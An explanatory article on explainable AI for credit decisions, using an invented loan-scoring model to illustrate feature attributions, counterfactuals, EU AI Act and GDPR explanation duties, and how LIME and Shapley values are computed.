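# Making explanations of AI decisions robust, traceable and secure, and testing whether they are

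## What it means to explain an AI decision

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science in which researchers try to give people a usable account of what an AI system did and why. People need such accounts when AI systems help decide something important about a person, such as whether a bank lends to them, whether an employer interviews them, or how much benefit an authority pays them. Most of these systems rely on a model, a mathematical function that turns facts about a person into a number or a category. Developers usually fit the model to past cases by machine learning. Some models are simple enough to write on one line, but others pass their inputs through so many steps that even their developers cannot follow a single calculation from beginning to end. Specialists call these models black boxes.

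*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an explanation as any evidence or reasoning that bears on what a system produced or how it works. The definition is deliberately broad. A bank could meet it with a page of code, a list of reasons or a description of its procedures, but a rejected customer would learn very different things from each. The differences are easier to see in a model small enough to check by hand.

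### The loan case

Suppose that a bank uses an invented model with three inputs. I is 1 if the applicant has a low income, D is 1 if she has high debt, and L is 1 if she has made a late payment; otherwise each is 0. The model computes a risk score:

Risk score = 0.10 + 0.10I + 0.20D + 0.10L + 0.20ID

The last term is an interaction, which adds 0.20 only when low income and high debt occur together. The bank refuses any applicant whose score is 0.50 or more. The invented applicant has all three problems, so her score is 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.70, and the bank refuses the loan.

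Real scorecards often look similar. FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a US bank regulator's examination manual whose text dates from March 2007, describes application scores in which the lender assigns points to facts such as income level and length of employment and then adds them up. (Many commercial credit scores run the other way from the invented one, with a higher number for a lower risk.)

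Three inputs with two values each allow only eight kinds of applicant, so the whole behaviour of the invented model fits in a table.

| Low income | High debt | Late payment | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.10 | grant |
| yes | no | no | 0.20 | grant |
| no | yes | no | 0.30 | grant |
| no | no | yes | 0.20 | grant |
| yes | no | yes | 0.30 | grant |
| no | yes | yes | 0.40 | grant |
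| yes | yes | no | 0.60 | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.70 | refuse |

The bank refuses exactly the applicants who have both a low income and high debt. A late payment raises any applicant's score by 0.10, but with the limit at 0.50, this never changes the outcome.

Even a model this simple permits several kinds of explanation. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, measured from a comparison point, which is a reference input or set of inputs. If the comparison point is an applicant with none of the three problems, whose score is 0.10, the attribution divides the 0.60 difference between the two applicants' scores among income, debt and late payment. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input for which the model would have decided differently. Without the high debt, but with everything else unchanged, the rejected applicant would have scored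 0.30 and got the loan. A sufficient reason is a smallest set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. Here, that set is low income and high debt.

### Score, decision, human judgement and justification

The formula fully explains the score of 0.70 but not the refusal, which also depends on how the lender uses the score. *Cut-Off Score*, an entry in the Open Risk Manual, an online reference work on risk management, describes how the lender compares the score with a threshold, the cut-off. The result either triggers the decision directly or prompts further action by management. The FDIC notes that banks set their cut-offs according to how much risk they want to carry. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) distinguishes more generally between estimating a risk, which is a statistical task, and making a decision from it, which depends on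 subjective choices about which outcomes are preferable.

Moving the invented bank's cut-off can change the decision or the reason for it, even if the formula stays the same. At 0.75, the same applicant gets her loan. At 0.65, the bank still refuses her, but the late payment is now decisive, because without it she would have scored 0.60 and passed. A feature attribution for the score would be identical under all three cut-offs, so she cannot learn from it alone what decided her case.

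The word "output" can refer to a decision or to the score behind it, so the two are easy to confuse. Phillips and colleagues treat the approval or denial of a loan as the system's output, whereas Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, use a function that outputs a score and apply the threshold afterwards. Anyone who offers to "explain the output" should therefore say whether they mean the score or the decision. A real loan decision may also depend on the interest rate and the bank's business strategy, neither of which has to be in the model (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, 2023, *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*).

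An explanation also has to cover what people did. Credit systems regularly let staff overrule the automated result in either direction, which the Open Risk Manual calls an override. A loan officer at the invented bank might approve the applicant at 0.70 because she has just signed a better employment contract. The officer might also refuse someone with a score of 0.30 because the payslips look forged, and the formula would not explain that refusal. Decisions to follow the model need explaining too. One officer may reopen the file and check the debts before confirming a refusal, while another confirms forty refusals in a morning, and the applicants may all receive identical letters. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the ICO, the British data protection regulator, therefore asks organisations to make clear how and why a person reached a judgement with the help of an AI output.

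None of this establishes that refusing the loan was right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, wants a bank to justify its decision as a judge is expected to justify a ruling, by giving the facts, the applicable rules and an argument that leads from them to the outcome. Nobody expects the judge to describe which neurons fired as she decided. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use "justification" more broadly, to mean showing that using the model at all is defensible for everyone it may affect. They place the burden of showing this on developers and decision-making authorities. They acknowledge an opposing view, which they attribute to Dishaw, that a justification must convey the reasons for the particular decision.

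The loan case shows why both questions should be asked. Suppose the high debt on file belongs to another customer with the same name. The refusal is then unjustified, even though the model calculated correctly, the bank applied its cut-off correctly and the officer followed the procedure. Or suppose all the facts are right, but the bank never checked whether these three facts predict default among its own customers. Even an exact account of how the model produced the 0.70 would not reveal that the bank had skipped this check.

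### One decision or the whole model

Specialists call an explanation of a single decision local and an account of a model's general behaviour global. The two can differ even when both are correct. If the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, high debt adds 0.30 to the invented score on average, but because debt and income interact, it adds 0.20 for people with an adequate income and 0.40 for people with a low one. Telling the refused applicant that debt "typically adds 0.30" would therefore mislead her about her own score, even though it is true of the model. Górski similarly warns that a credit-scoring model may in general put half its weight on income while credit history settles a particular case.

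How the explanation is obtained also matters. The invented formula is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can follow its calculation without a separate explanation procedure. Suppose instead that a software company keeps the formula secret, and the bank can only send in three facts and receive a score. Any explanation of that score must then be a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after the model has been built. Phillips and colleagues point out that many such procedures work without information about the model's internals, provided that they can query it with chosen inputs. Eight queries are enough to get the score for every combination of three yes-or-no inputs, but twenty such inputs have more than a million combinations, so the procedure will usually have to sample and simplify.

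That simplification can introduce falsehoods. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing systems, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so by definition loses information. They also argue that a developer's claim that a model is inherently interpretable still needs checking. For example, the bank may have a one-line formula in its manual but run a newer version on its servers.

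### Who needs the explanation

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, defines two of the parties. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system professionally and under their own authority. In the loan case, the software company is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and the applicant is the affected person. An auditor, from inside or outside the bank, checks what the others have done.

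The software company needs explanations that expose faults across many cases, such as a weight that comes from a data-entry error. It can explain the score of 0.70 but perhaps not the refusal, because it may not know the bank's cut-off. Scantamburlo and colleagues observe that different departments or companies often do the modelling and the deciding, and they hold the modeller responsible for passing on the information that the decision-maker needs. For the bank, this includes what the score measures and where it is unreliable. A loan officer without that knowledge has no good basis for departing from the score and little to tell the customer.

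The applicant's needs are more personal. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an early and influential proposal, sets three aims for explanations: to help the applicant understand why the decision was made, to give grounds for contesting it, and to show what would have to change for a better result. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) lists questions that an explanation might answer, and they are easy to answer for the invented model. The main factors were low income and high debt in combination. Removing the debt would have changed the decision, but removing the late payment would not. A neighbour with the same debt and the same late payment got a loan because his income was adequate and his score was 0.40.

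An explanation may answer these questions well and still be a poor basis for challenging the decision. Huang and Grote define contestability by whether a person has enough information to demand that the decision be revoked, and they find counterfactual explanations inefficient for detecting errors in the data. For example, a bank may have someone else's debt on a loan applicant's file. If the bank sends her a counterfactual about income ("with a higher income you would have got the loan"), she learns nothing about the mistake and needs to see the inputs to find it.

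Advice about the future can also fail because the decision rule may change. Clearing the debt would bring her score down to 0.30, but if the bank lowers its cut-off to 0.25 before she reapplies, it will refuse her again. Günther and colleagues show that readers take this kind of advice from formally correct counterfactuals, and propose that whoever issues an explanation should state what can and cannot be concluded from it.

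An auditor cannot rely on the letter, and needs the model version, the inputs, the cut-off and the officer's role in the decision to check it, for this case and many others.

### Five properties that can come apart

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg insisted on keeping the two apart, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still makes the same distinction.

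Suppose that the invented bank tells every refused applicant with a late payment on file, always in the same words, that the late payment was the reason. The explanation is plausible because people expect lenders to dislike late payments. The bank logs the model version, the inputs, the text and the name of the officer, and it protects the log so that nobody can alter it or read it without permission. But the explanation is false, because without the late payment the score would have been 0.60 and the bank would still have refused. The log is evidence only that the bank sent the false explanation. The applicant may spend a year paying every bill on time and then be refused again. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences.

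The late payment also shows why anyone claiming that an explanation is faithful must specify whether they mean faithful to the score or to the decision. The late payment added 0.10 to the score but did not lead to the refusal, so an explanation that cites it can be faithful to the score without being faithful to the decision.

An explanation can also be faithful but implausible, which is less dangerous but common enough to matter. The bank could write, truthfully, that the late payment made no difference to the outcome, and an applicant who has heard for years that late payments ruin a credit record may not believe it. Her disbelief is evidence only about the explanation's plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because if they already understood the model they would not need one. In the loan case anyone can compare the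 letter with the formula, but for a black box researchers have to use indirect tests, each with its own assumptions, and these usually show a degree of faithfulness rather than a yes or no.

An explanation can be faithful even when the decision is bad. If the applicant would have repaid every instalment, the refusal was a mistake, but an explanation of it can still be completely accurate. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, apply the same reasoning to discrimination: an explanation that correctly shows a model's bias is faithful.

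Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same under changes that should not matter, such as running the procedure again. For example, the bank's software might search for a counterfactual from a random starting point. On Monday it returns "without the high debt you would have got the loan", and on Tuesday, for the same applicant, "with an adequate income you would have got the loan". Both statements are true and reasonable, and the bank has a protected record of each run. But the applicant's plans for the coming year now depend on which day she asked. The system itself is robust here, since the score is 0.70 both times, and only the explanation has changed.

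Traceability is the ability to reconstruct later which data, model, settings and people produced a decision and its explanation. The bank might send an applicant a letter that is correct, convincing and the same on every run, then overwrite the model at the next monthly update without keeping the old weights or the cut-off. If the applicant complains two years later, nobody can show that the letter was correct. The bank would need an explanation record, which is the stored data needed to reproduce one explanation and to show what the recipient was told.

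Security is the protection of an explanation, and of the model and records behind it, against deliberate tampering and against leaks of confidential information. Tampering is the more obvious danger, since even a complete record is unreliable if any employee can change an entry unnoticed. Leaks can occur without any misconduct at the bank. Phillips and colleagues warn that several explanations together may expose information that a single one does not. Suppose the bank prints the exact score in every letter, faithfully and with full records. A competitor who knows the general shape of the formula then needs only five letters, one from an applicant with no problems, three from applicants with one problem each, and one from an applicant with both low income and high debt. If their scores are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.60, the competitor can recover every weight in the model by subtraction.

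## What the AI Act requires, stated as things that can be tested

The AI Act spreads the relevant duties over several articles that bind different parties, and no single article requires an explanation to be faithful, stable, traceable and secure. Most of the duties concern the AI system itself, not explanations of it, and nearly all apply only to high-risk systems. These are AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I), and AI for certain sensitive uses (Annex III), such as checking a person's creditworthiness, filtering job applications and deciding who is entitled to public benefits. The invented bank's scoring model is therefore high-risk, although a model that only looked for financial fraud would not be.

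### What the deployer owes the person affected

Article 86 gives the refused applicant a right to an explanation from the deployer, here the bank. Under the consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the bank based its decision on the output of an Annex III system, the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers every Annex III area except critical infrastructure.

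A letter that met both demands would state that the model gave her a score of 0.70, that the bank refuses at scores of 0.50 or more, and that an officer confirmed the refusal. It would also state whether the officer opened the file, and it would name low income together with high debt as the main elements. An auditor could check each statement against the model, the bank's settings and the officer's notes. The article does not prescribe a method of explanation or require the bank to disclose the formula.

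The Act is less clear about how much an officer may contribute before a decision is no longer based on the model's output. Recital 171, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's binding articles, refers to decisions based mainly on the output. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) favour a wider reading in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian social affairs ministry. They argue that Article 86 must add something to existing data protection law, and therefore covers any use of the output that could by its nature materially influence the result. On that reading, the bank owes an explanation even when an officer reopens the file and checks the debts before confirming the refusal.

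Article 6(3) exempts some systems with uses listed in Annex III from the high-risk category if they do not materially influence decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner accept that Article 86 does not cover a system that is exempt at the provider's level. But a bank that uses a high-risk system cannot avoid the duty to explain by claiming that it used the system only for a minor task. Otherwise any deployer could avoid the duty by making the same claim.

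Under Article 26(11), deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must also tell those people that the system is in use. Without this notice, the applicant might never learn that there was an AI system to ask about.

### What the provider owes the deployer and the authorities

Because the bank can explain only what it understands, Article 13 requires the provider, here the software company, to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use. The instructions must give the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity at which the provider tested the system. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The qualifier "where applicable" means that not every provider has to build an explanation function. One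 test of Article 13 is to give the instructions to a loan officer who has never seen the model. She should be able to tell what a score of 0.70 measures, whether it is a probability of default, and for which customers the score is unreliable.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to build the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, and disregard or override it. The deployer has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26(2)). A bank could test this by adding files with known mistakes, such as another customer's debt, to an officer's ordinary work and counting how many she catches. An officer who confirms forty refusals in a morning would probably miss many of them.

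Article 11 and Annex IV require the provider to prepare technical documentation for the authorities before the system goes on the market, and to keep it up to date. It covers the system's general logic, main design choices and tests, with dated and signed test reports. These provisions give the applicant no right to see it. Ling and Fischer (2026) note in *The EU AI Act* that small and medium-sized companies, and now those with fewer than 750 employees that meet certain financial limits, may use a simplified form. The obvious test is to have an outside specialist try to rebuild the model from the file and check whether it gives 0.70 for the same applicant.

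Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. An applicant who complains after two years could find that a company outside the financial sector had lawfully deleted the logs. A bank may have to keep them for longer, because the Act makes financial institutions treat them as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

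For systems that it oversees directly, the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, can impose fines up to five years after an infringement. Ling and Fischer advise companies to consider that period when deciding how long to keep logs and documentation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, also lets the Office order a company to keep data or explain its system. These powers mainly concern systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider and systems inside very large online platforms, so they would not apply to the invented bank.

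Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and to remain consistently so throughout their lifecycles. Robustness here means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies. Cybersecurity includes resisting outsiders who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance, for example by corrupting its training data or feeding it inputs designed to mislead it.

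### Whether these requirements extend to explanations

Articles 12 and 15 refer to the system. Applying them to the system's explanations is an inference, and its strength depends on where those explanations come from.

Suppose the software company builds an explanation function into its product, so that the officer sees a list of reasons with every score. The function is then part of what the provider has placed on the market, and its text is arguably one of the system's outputs. Article 14 supports this view by mentioning the interpretation tools and methods available to the people who oversee the system. If an intruder could change the displayed reasons without changing the score, an authority would have good grounds for calling this a cybersecurity failure under Article 15.

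Suppose the bank buys only the score and produces its letters with a separate program. Article 15 binds the provider, which did not make that program. The system can pass any robustness test on its scores while the letters vary, as the applicant's did between Monday and Tuesday. Article 12 does not mention explanations either, so a log could satisfy its wording by recording the input and the score, even if nobody kept the letter.

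For the bank's own letters, Article 86 and its purpose provide a better argument. Recital 171 describes the explanation as a basis on which people can exercise their rights. An explanation that is false, or that changes from day to day for no reason, cannot serve that purpose because the applicant would not know what to contest. Recital 27 also helps, since it counts appropriate traceability and explainability as part of transparency. However, that passage summarises voluntary ethical principles, and a recital can guide the reading of an article but does not create a duty. An organisation that tests its explanations for stability and protects them from tampering is therefore following a reasonable interpretation of the Act, and should describe it as an interpretation.

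### When the duties apply

The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. Its recitals cite the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. Under the amended Article 113, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 8 to 15, 19 and 26, apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems.

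Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not mention, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended article, still gives that general date. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page gave the same date before the amendment.

People may not be able to use the right in Article 86 yet. It applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1, one of the postponed sections. According to slides on the 2025 proposal for the amendment, available from the Council of the EU, which discuss the effect on Article 86, no system counts as high-risk as long as Section 1 does not apply. Ling and Fischer, writing the day after the August date, do not list Article 86 among the rules that had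 become applicable.

On the reading in the slides, Article 86 is in force but has nothing to apply to until 2 December 2027. An applicant could reply that the article refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list exists whether or not Article 6 applies. The reading in the slides is more convincing, because Article 86 also calls these systems high-risk and only Article 6 classifies the systems in the annex as high-risk. However, slides on a proposal have no authority over the final text.

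Even after that date, under the amended Article 111(2), the Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already in use when Chapter III takes effect only if the systems' designs later change significantly. If the invented bank had installed its model in 2025 and left the design alone, its applicants could lack a right under Article 86 indefinitely. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the designs stay the same, so someone whose benefit claim fails may gain a right that a bank customer lacks.

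### The right that already exists in data protection law

The refused applicant can already use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, without waiting for the AI Act. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. They can request it from the controller, the organisation that determines why and how their data are processed.

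The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained these words in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be sufficient.

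The ruling provides a firmer legal basis for requiring faithful explanations than anything in the AI Act's text. A letter that gives the late payment as the reason, however clear, does not describe the principles actually applied to the invented applicant. The suggestion about different data is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as the one about her high debt.

The company in the Austrian case had relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a controller that considers the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law may not contain a general rule that excludes access whenever a trade secret is at stake. So even if the software company keeps its formula secret, the bank still needs enough access to it, directly or through the company, to answer the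 applicant and to satisfy an authority that checks the answer. In a later case, C-502/25, the Court added no guidance because it dismissed the reference as manifestly inadmissible.

Under Article 86(3) of the AI Act, Article 86 applies only to the extent that other Union law does not already provide the same right. It now covers fewer cases than when it was drafted. Wendehorst and Dorffner write that the European Parliament added the article late in the negotiations, partly because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions seemed not to cover cases in which a person reviewed the file. In December 2023, however, the Court decided in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) that a credit agency's automated score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that this removed much of the need for a separate right.

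From 20 November 2026, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) will also entitle consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation when a creditworthiness check involves automated processing of their data. The refused loan applicant will probably find most of what she needs in that directive and the GDPR. Article 86 will matter more to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects after reading both the file and the model's ranking, because he has no equivalent of the credit directive and may fall outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

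### Standards that are still drafts

Neither the Act nor the case law sets numerical limits, such as how many letters may change on a second run before an explanation counts as unstable. Technical standards should supply some of this detail. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, but only after the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal.

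The relevant European texts are prEN 18229-1 on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness, and prEN 18282 on cybersecurity. The prefix "pr" means that they are drafts and may still change. A supplier that advertises conformity with one of them gains no presumption of conformity with the Act. Two international documents are also relevant: ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging in AI systems, and ISO/IEC TS 6254 covers approaches to explainability. An international document gives no presumption of conformity either, unless the European standards bodies adopt it and the Commission then publishes the reference.

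Official guidance is also late. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports that the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. It published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 June. The amended Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. For now, organisations have to choose their own measures and justify them.

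### From legal phrases to measurable properties

Sovrano and colleagues make the most direct attempt to help with that choice by comparing explanation methods with what they take the Act to require. One of them, a legal expert, read the provisions and coded which properties each requires. For Article 86, the team treats four as mandatory: the explanation should name only factors that influenced the output, omit none that did, stay stable, and be short. They treat resistance to deliberate manipulation as a partial requirement. Completeness, meaning coverage of the model's full rationale, is required for the documentation under Article 11 but not for Article 86.

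The team then chose ten methods that can be applied to any model, each cited in at least ten of thirty recent surveys. They scored each method on each property from 1 (not exhibited) to 5 (fully exhibited). ChatGPT proposed the first scores, and the team changed every one after consulting the literature. They ran no experiments of their own for the scores.

The team combines the scores by giving mandatory properties a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partial ones 0.5. They take the weighted average within each of three groups (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), then average the three results equally. A method also has to suit the provision, so one that describes only the whole model, for example, scores zero for Article 86, which concerns an individual decision.

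For example, SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method, scores 5 and 5 for faithfulness, 4 and 4 for robustness, and 3 for brevity under Article 86. Dividing by five gives group values of 1.00, 0.80 and 0.60. Their average is 0.80, the highest result for this article.

Anchors, a method that looks for a short if-then rule behind a prediction, ranks second with 0.68, which shows a weakness in the formula. Anchors gets the lowest possible score for stability, because its random search can return a different rule each time. The team classes stability as mandatory, yet a top score for brevity makes up the loss. Because scores are divided by five, a property that a method does not exhibit at all still earns 0.20. The ranking lists only RuleSHAP in third place, with 0.67, but by the published scores CEM and DiCE tie with it. Both methods search for small changes to the input and, like Anchors,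 score 1 for stability.

Sovrano and colleagues raised and lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the ranking of the methods did not change. They did not vary the 1-to-5 scores, which rest on judgement and matter at least as much. They state that the scores are meaningful only relative to the other methods in the comparison and do not prove legal compliance, and they leave trials in real deployments to future work. They also suggest setting a minimum for each property before choosing a method, although their formula does not include one. This suggestion is more useful to the invented bank than the ranking, because if the law requires stability, the bank should reject any method that fails on it, however short its explanations are.

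Their list of properties is fairly short. A fuller one comes from Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2023), who reviewed how researchers evaluate explanations in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* and arrived at twelve properties. Six concern content:

- **Correctness:** how faithful the explanation is to the model.
- **Completeness:** how much of the model's behaviour it covers.
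- **Consistency:** whether identical inputs get identical explanations.
- **Continuity:** whether similar inputs get similar explanations.
- **Contrastivity:** how well it distinguishes this outcome from others.
- **Covariate complexity:** how complicated the factors in it are.

Three concern presentation: compactness (the explanation's size), composition (its format and organisation) and confidence (whether it shows how certain the model or the explanation is). The last three concern the reader: context (relevance to her needs), coherence (agreement with what she already knows or believes) and controllability (whether she can adjust or question the explanation). Coherence is close to plausibility rather than faithfulness.

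The table below links the legal phrases to these properties. The choice of properties and tests is an interpretation. The last column uses the invented loan refusal as an example. None of the twelve properties covers security or traceability, so the rows on tampering and logs need measures from outside the list.

| Legal phrase | Who owes it to whom | What to measure | Test on the invented loan refusal |
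|---|---|---|---|
| "role of the AI system" (Article 86) | Deployer to affected person | Correctness, context | The letter's account of the score, the cut-off and the officer's part matches the records |
| "main elements of the decision" (Article 86) | Deployer to affected person | Correctness, compactness | The letter names low income with high debt and does not blame the late payment |
| "clear and meaningful" (Article 86) | Deployer to affected person | Composition, covariate complexity, context | Applicants who read the letter can tell which facts to check or contest |
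| Procedure and principles "actually applied" (C-203/22, on the GDPR) | Controller to the person whose data it uses | Correctness, contrastivity | Removing the high debt in the live model gives 0.30 and a loan, as the letter states |
| Ability to interpret the output (Article 13) | Provider to deployer | Completeness, confidence, composition | An officer with only the instructions can tell what 0.70 means and where the score is unreliable |
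| Effective human oversight (Article 14) | Provider, through design; deployer, through staffing (Article 26) | Context, controllability | Officers find and overrule errors that the bank has planted in test files |
| Robustness (Article 15; extension to explanations inferred) | Provider, for the system | Consistency, continuity | Two runs on the same file give the same reasons |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15; extension to explanations inferred) | Provider, for the system | Resistance to tampering | An intruder cannot change the stated reasons unnoticed |
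| Automatic recording of events (Articles 12, 19 and 26; extension to explanations inferred) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs under their control | Reproducibility from records | An auditor can reproduce both the 0.70 and the letter |
| General logic and test reports (Article 11, Annex IV) | Provider to authorities | Correctness, completeness | A specialist can rebuild the model from the file and get 0.70 |

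## Computing feature attributions

A bank that has to name the main elements of a decision can read them off the invented loan formula, but not off a model with several hundred inputs, or features. For such a model, the usual substitute is a feature attribution. Developers mostly use one of three approaches. LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one near the case being explained. Shapley values average what each feature adds over every possible order of adding the features. Integrated gradients follow the slope of the output along a line from a comparison point to the case.

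These methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to mathematical choices that users rarely see, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. The loan model is small enough to show the effects of some of these choices.

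### LIME: fitting a simple model nearby

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. They reasoned that a model with tangled overall behaviour may still be roughly linear close to one particular case. The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the case in yes-or-no components that a reader can understand, such as the presence of a word in a text or of a patch in an image.
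2. Create variations of the case by switching off random selections of components.
3. Send each variation to the model and record the output.
4. Give each variation a weight that falls with its distance from the original case: weight = exp(−distance² / width²).
5. Pick at most K components and fit the linear model that makes the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ weight × (model output − linear output)², as small as possible.

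The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation.

For the refused applicant, the components are her low income, high debt and late payment. To keep chance out of the example, suppose the bank uses each of the eight possible combinations once. Suppose also that it keeps all three components, that the squared distance is the number of components changed, and that the width is about 0.85, so each change divides the weight by four. Her own file then has a weight of 1, a file with one change has a weight of 1/4, and a file with all three changed has a weight of 1/64. The fitted coefficients are 0.26 for income, 0.36 for debt and 0.10 for the late payment.

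A very large width makes all eight files count almost equally, and the coefficients become 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10. A very small width moves them towards 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10, the amounts her score would fall if each problem were removed on its own. The attribution for income therefore varies between 0.20 and 0.30, depending on a setting unrelated to the applicant or the model. Only the coefficient for the late payment stays the same, because the late payment does not interact with the other features.

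LIME needs no access to the model's internals and can explain a probability or a yes-or-no output. Its running time is roughly the number of variations multiplied by the time the model takes to answer each one. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 variations. Explaining a prediction from an image network took about ten minutes. Those times are from 2016, but running time still grows in the same way.

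The user has to choose the number of variations, the way of sampling them, the distance measure, the width and K. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) built four variants of LIME by combining two ways of sampling with two ways of weighting. They also discuss cases far from the decision boundary, where every variation near the applicant may lead to a refusal, leaving no difference for the linear model to explain. One remedy is to search for the nearest case with the opposite decision and run LIME there, but the result describes the neighbourhood of that case, which may not resemble the applicant's.

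Sometimes no linear model fits well even near the case. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the variations and showing the result to the user. A bank that uses LIME should do this routinely, since the coefficients look equally precise whether the fit is good or bad.

### Shapley values: averaging over every order

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. In an attribution, the features are the members, and the earnings are the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for the comparison point.

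Take a comparison applicant with none of the three problems, whose score is 0.10. Change her facts one at a time into those of the refused applicant, and note how much the score rises at each step. Low income adds 0.10 if the debt is not yet there, but 0.30 if it is. There are six possible orders:

| Order of adding | Low income adds | High debt adds | Late payment adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, late payment | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
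| income, late payment, debt | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| debt, income, late payment | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| debt, late payment, income | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| late payment, income, debt | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| late payment, debt, income | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.20** | **0.30** | **0.10** |

The averages add up to 0.60, which is 0.70 minus 0.10. Income and debt each complete the harmful pair in half of the orders, so they share the interaction of 0.20 equally.

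The general formula groups the orders by which features come before feature i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. The value v(S) is the output when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For income, the sum is 1/3 × 0.10 + 1/6 × 0.30 + 1/6 × 0.10 + 1/3 × 0.30 = 0.20.

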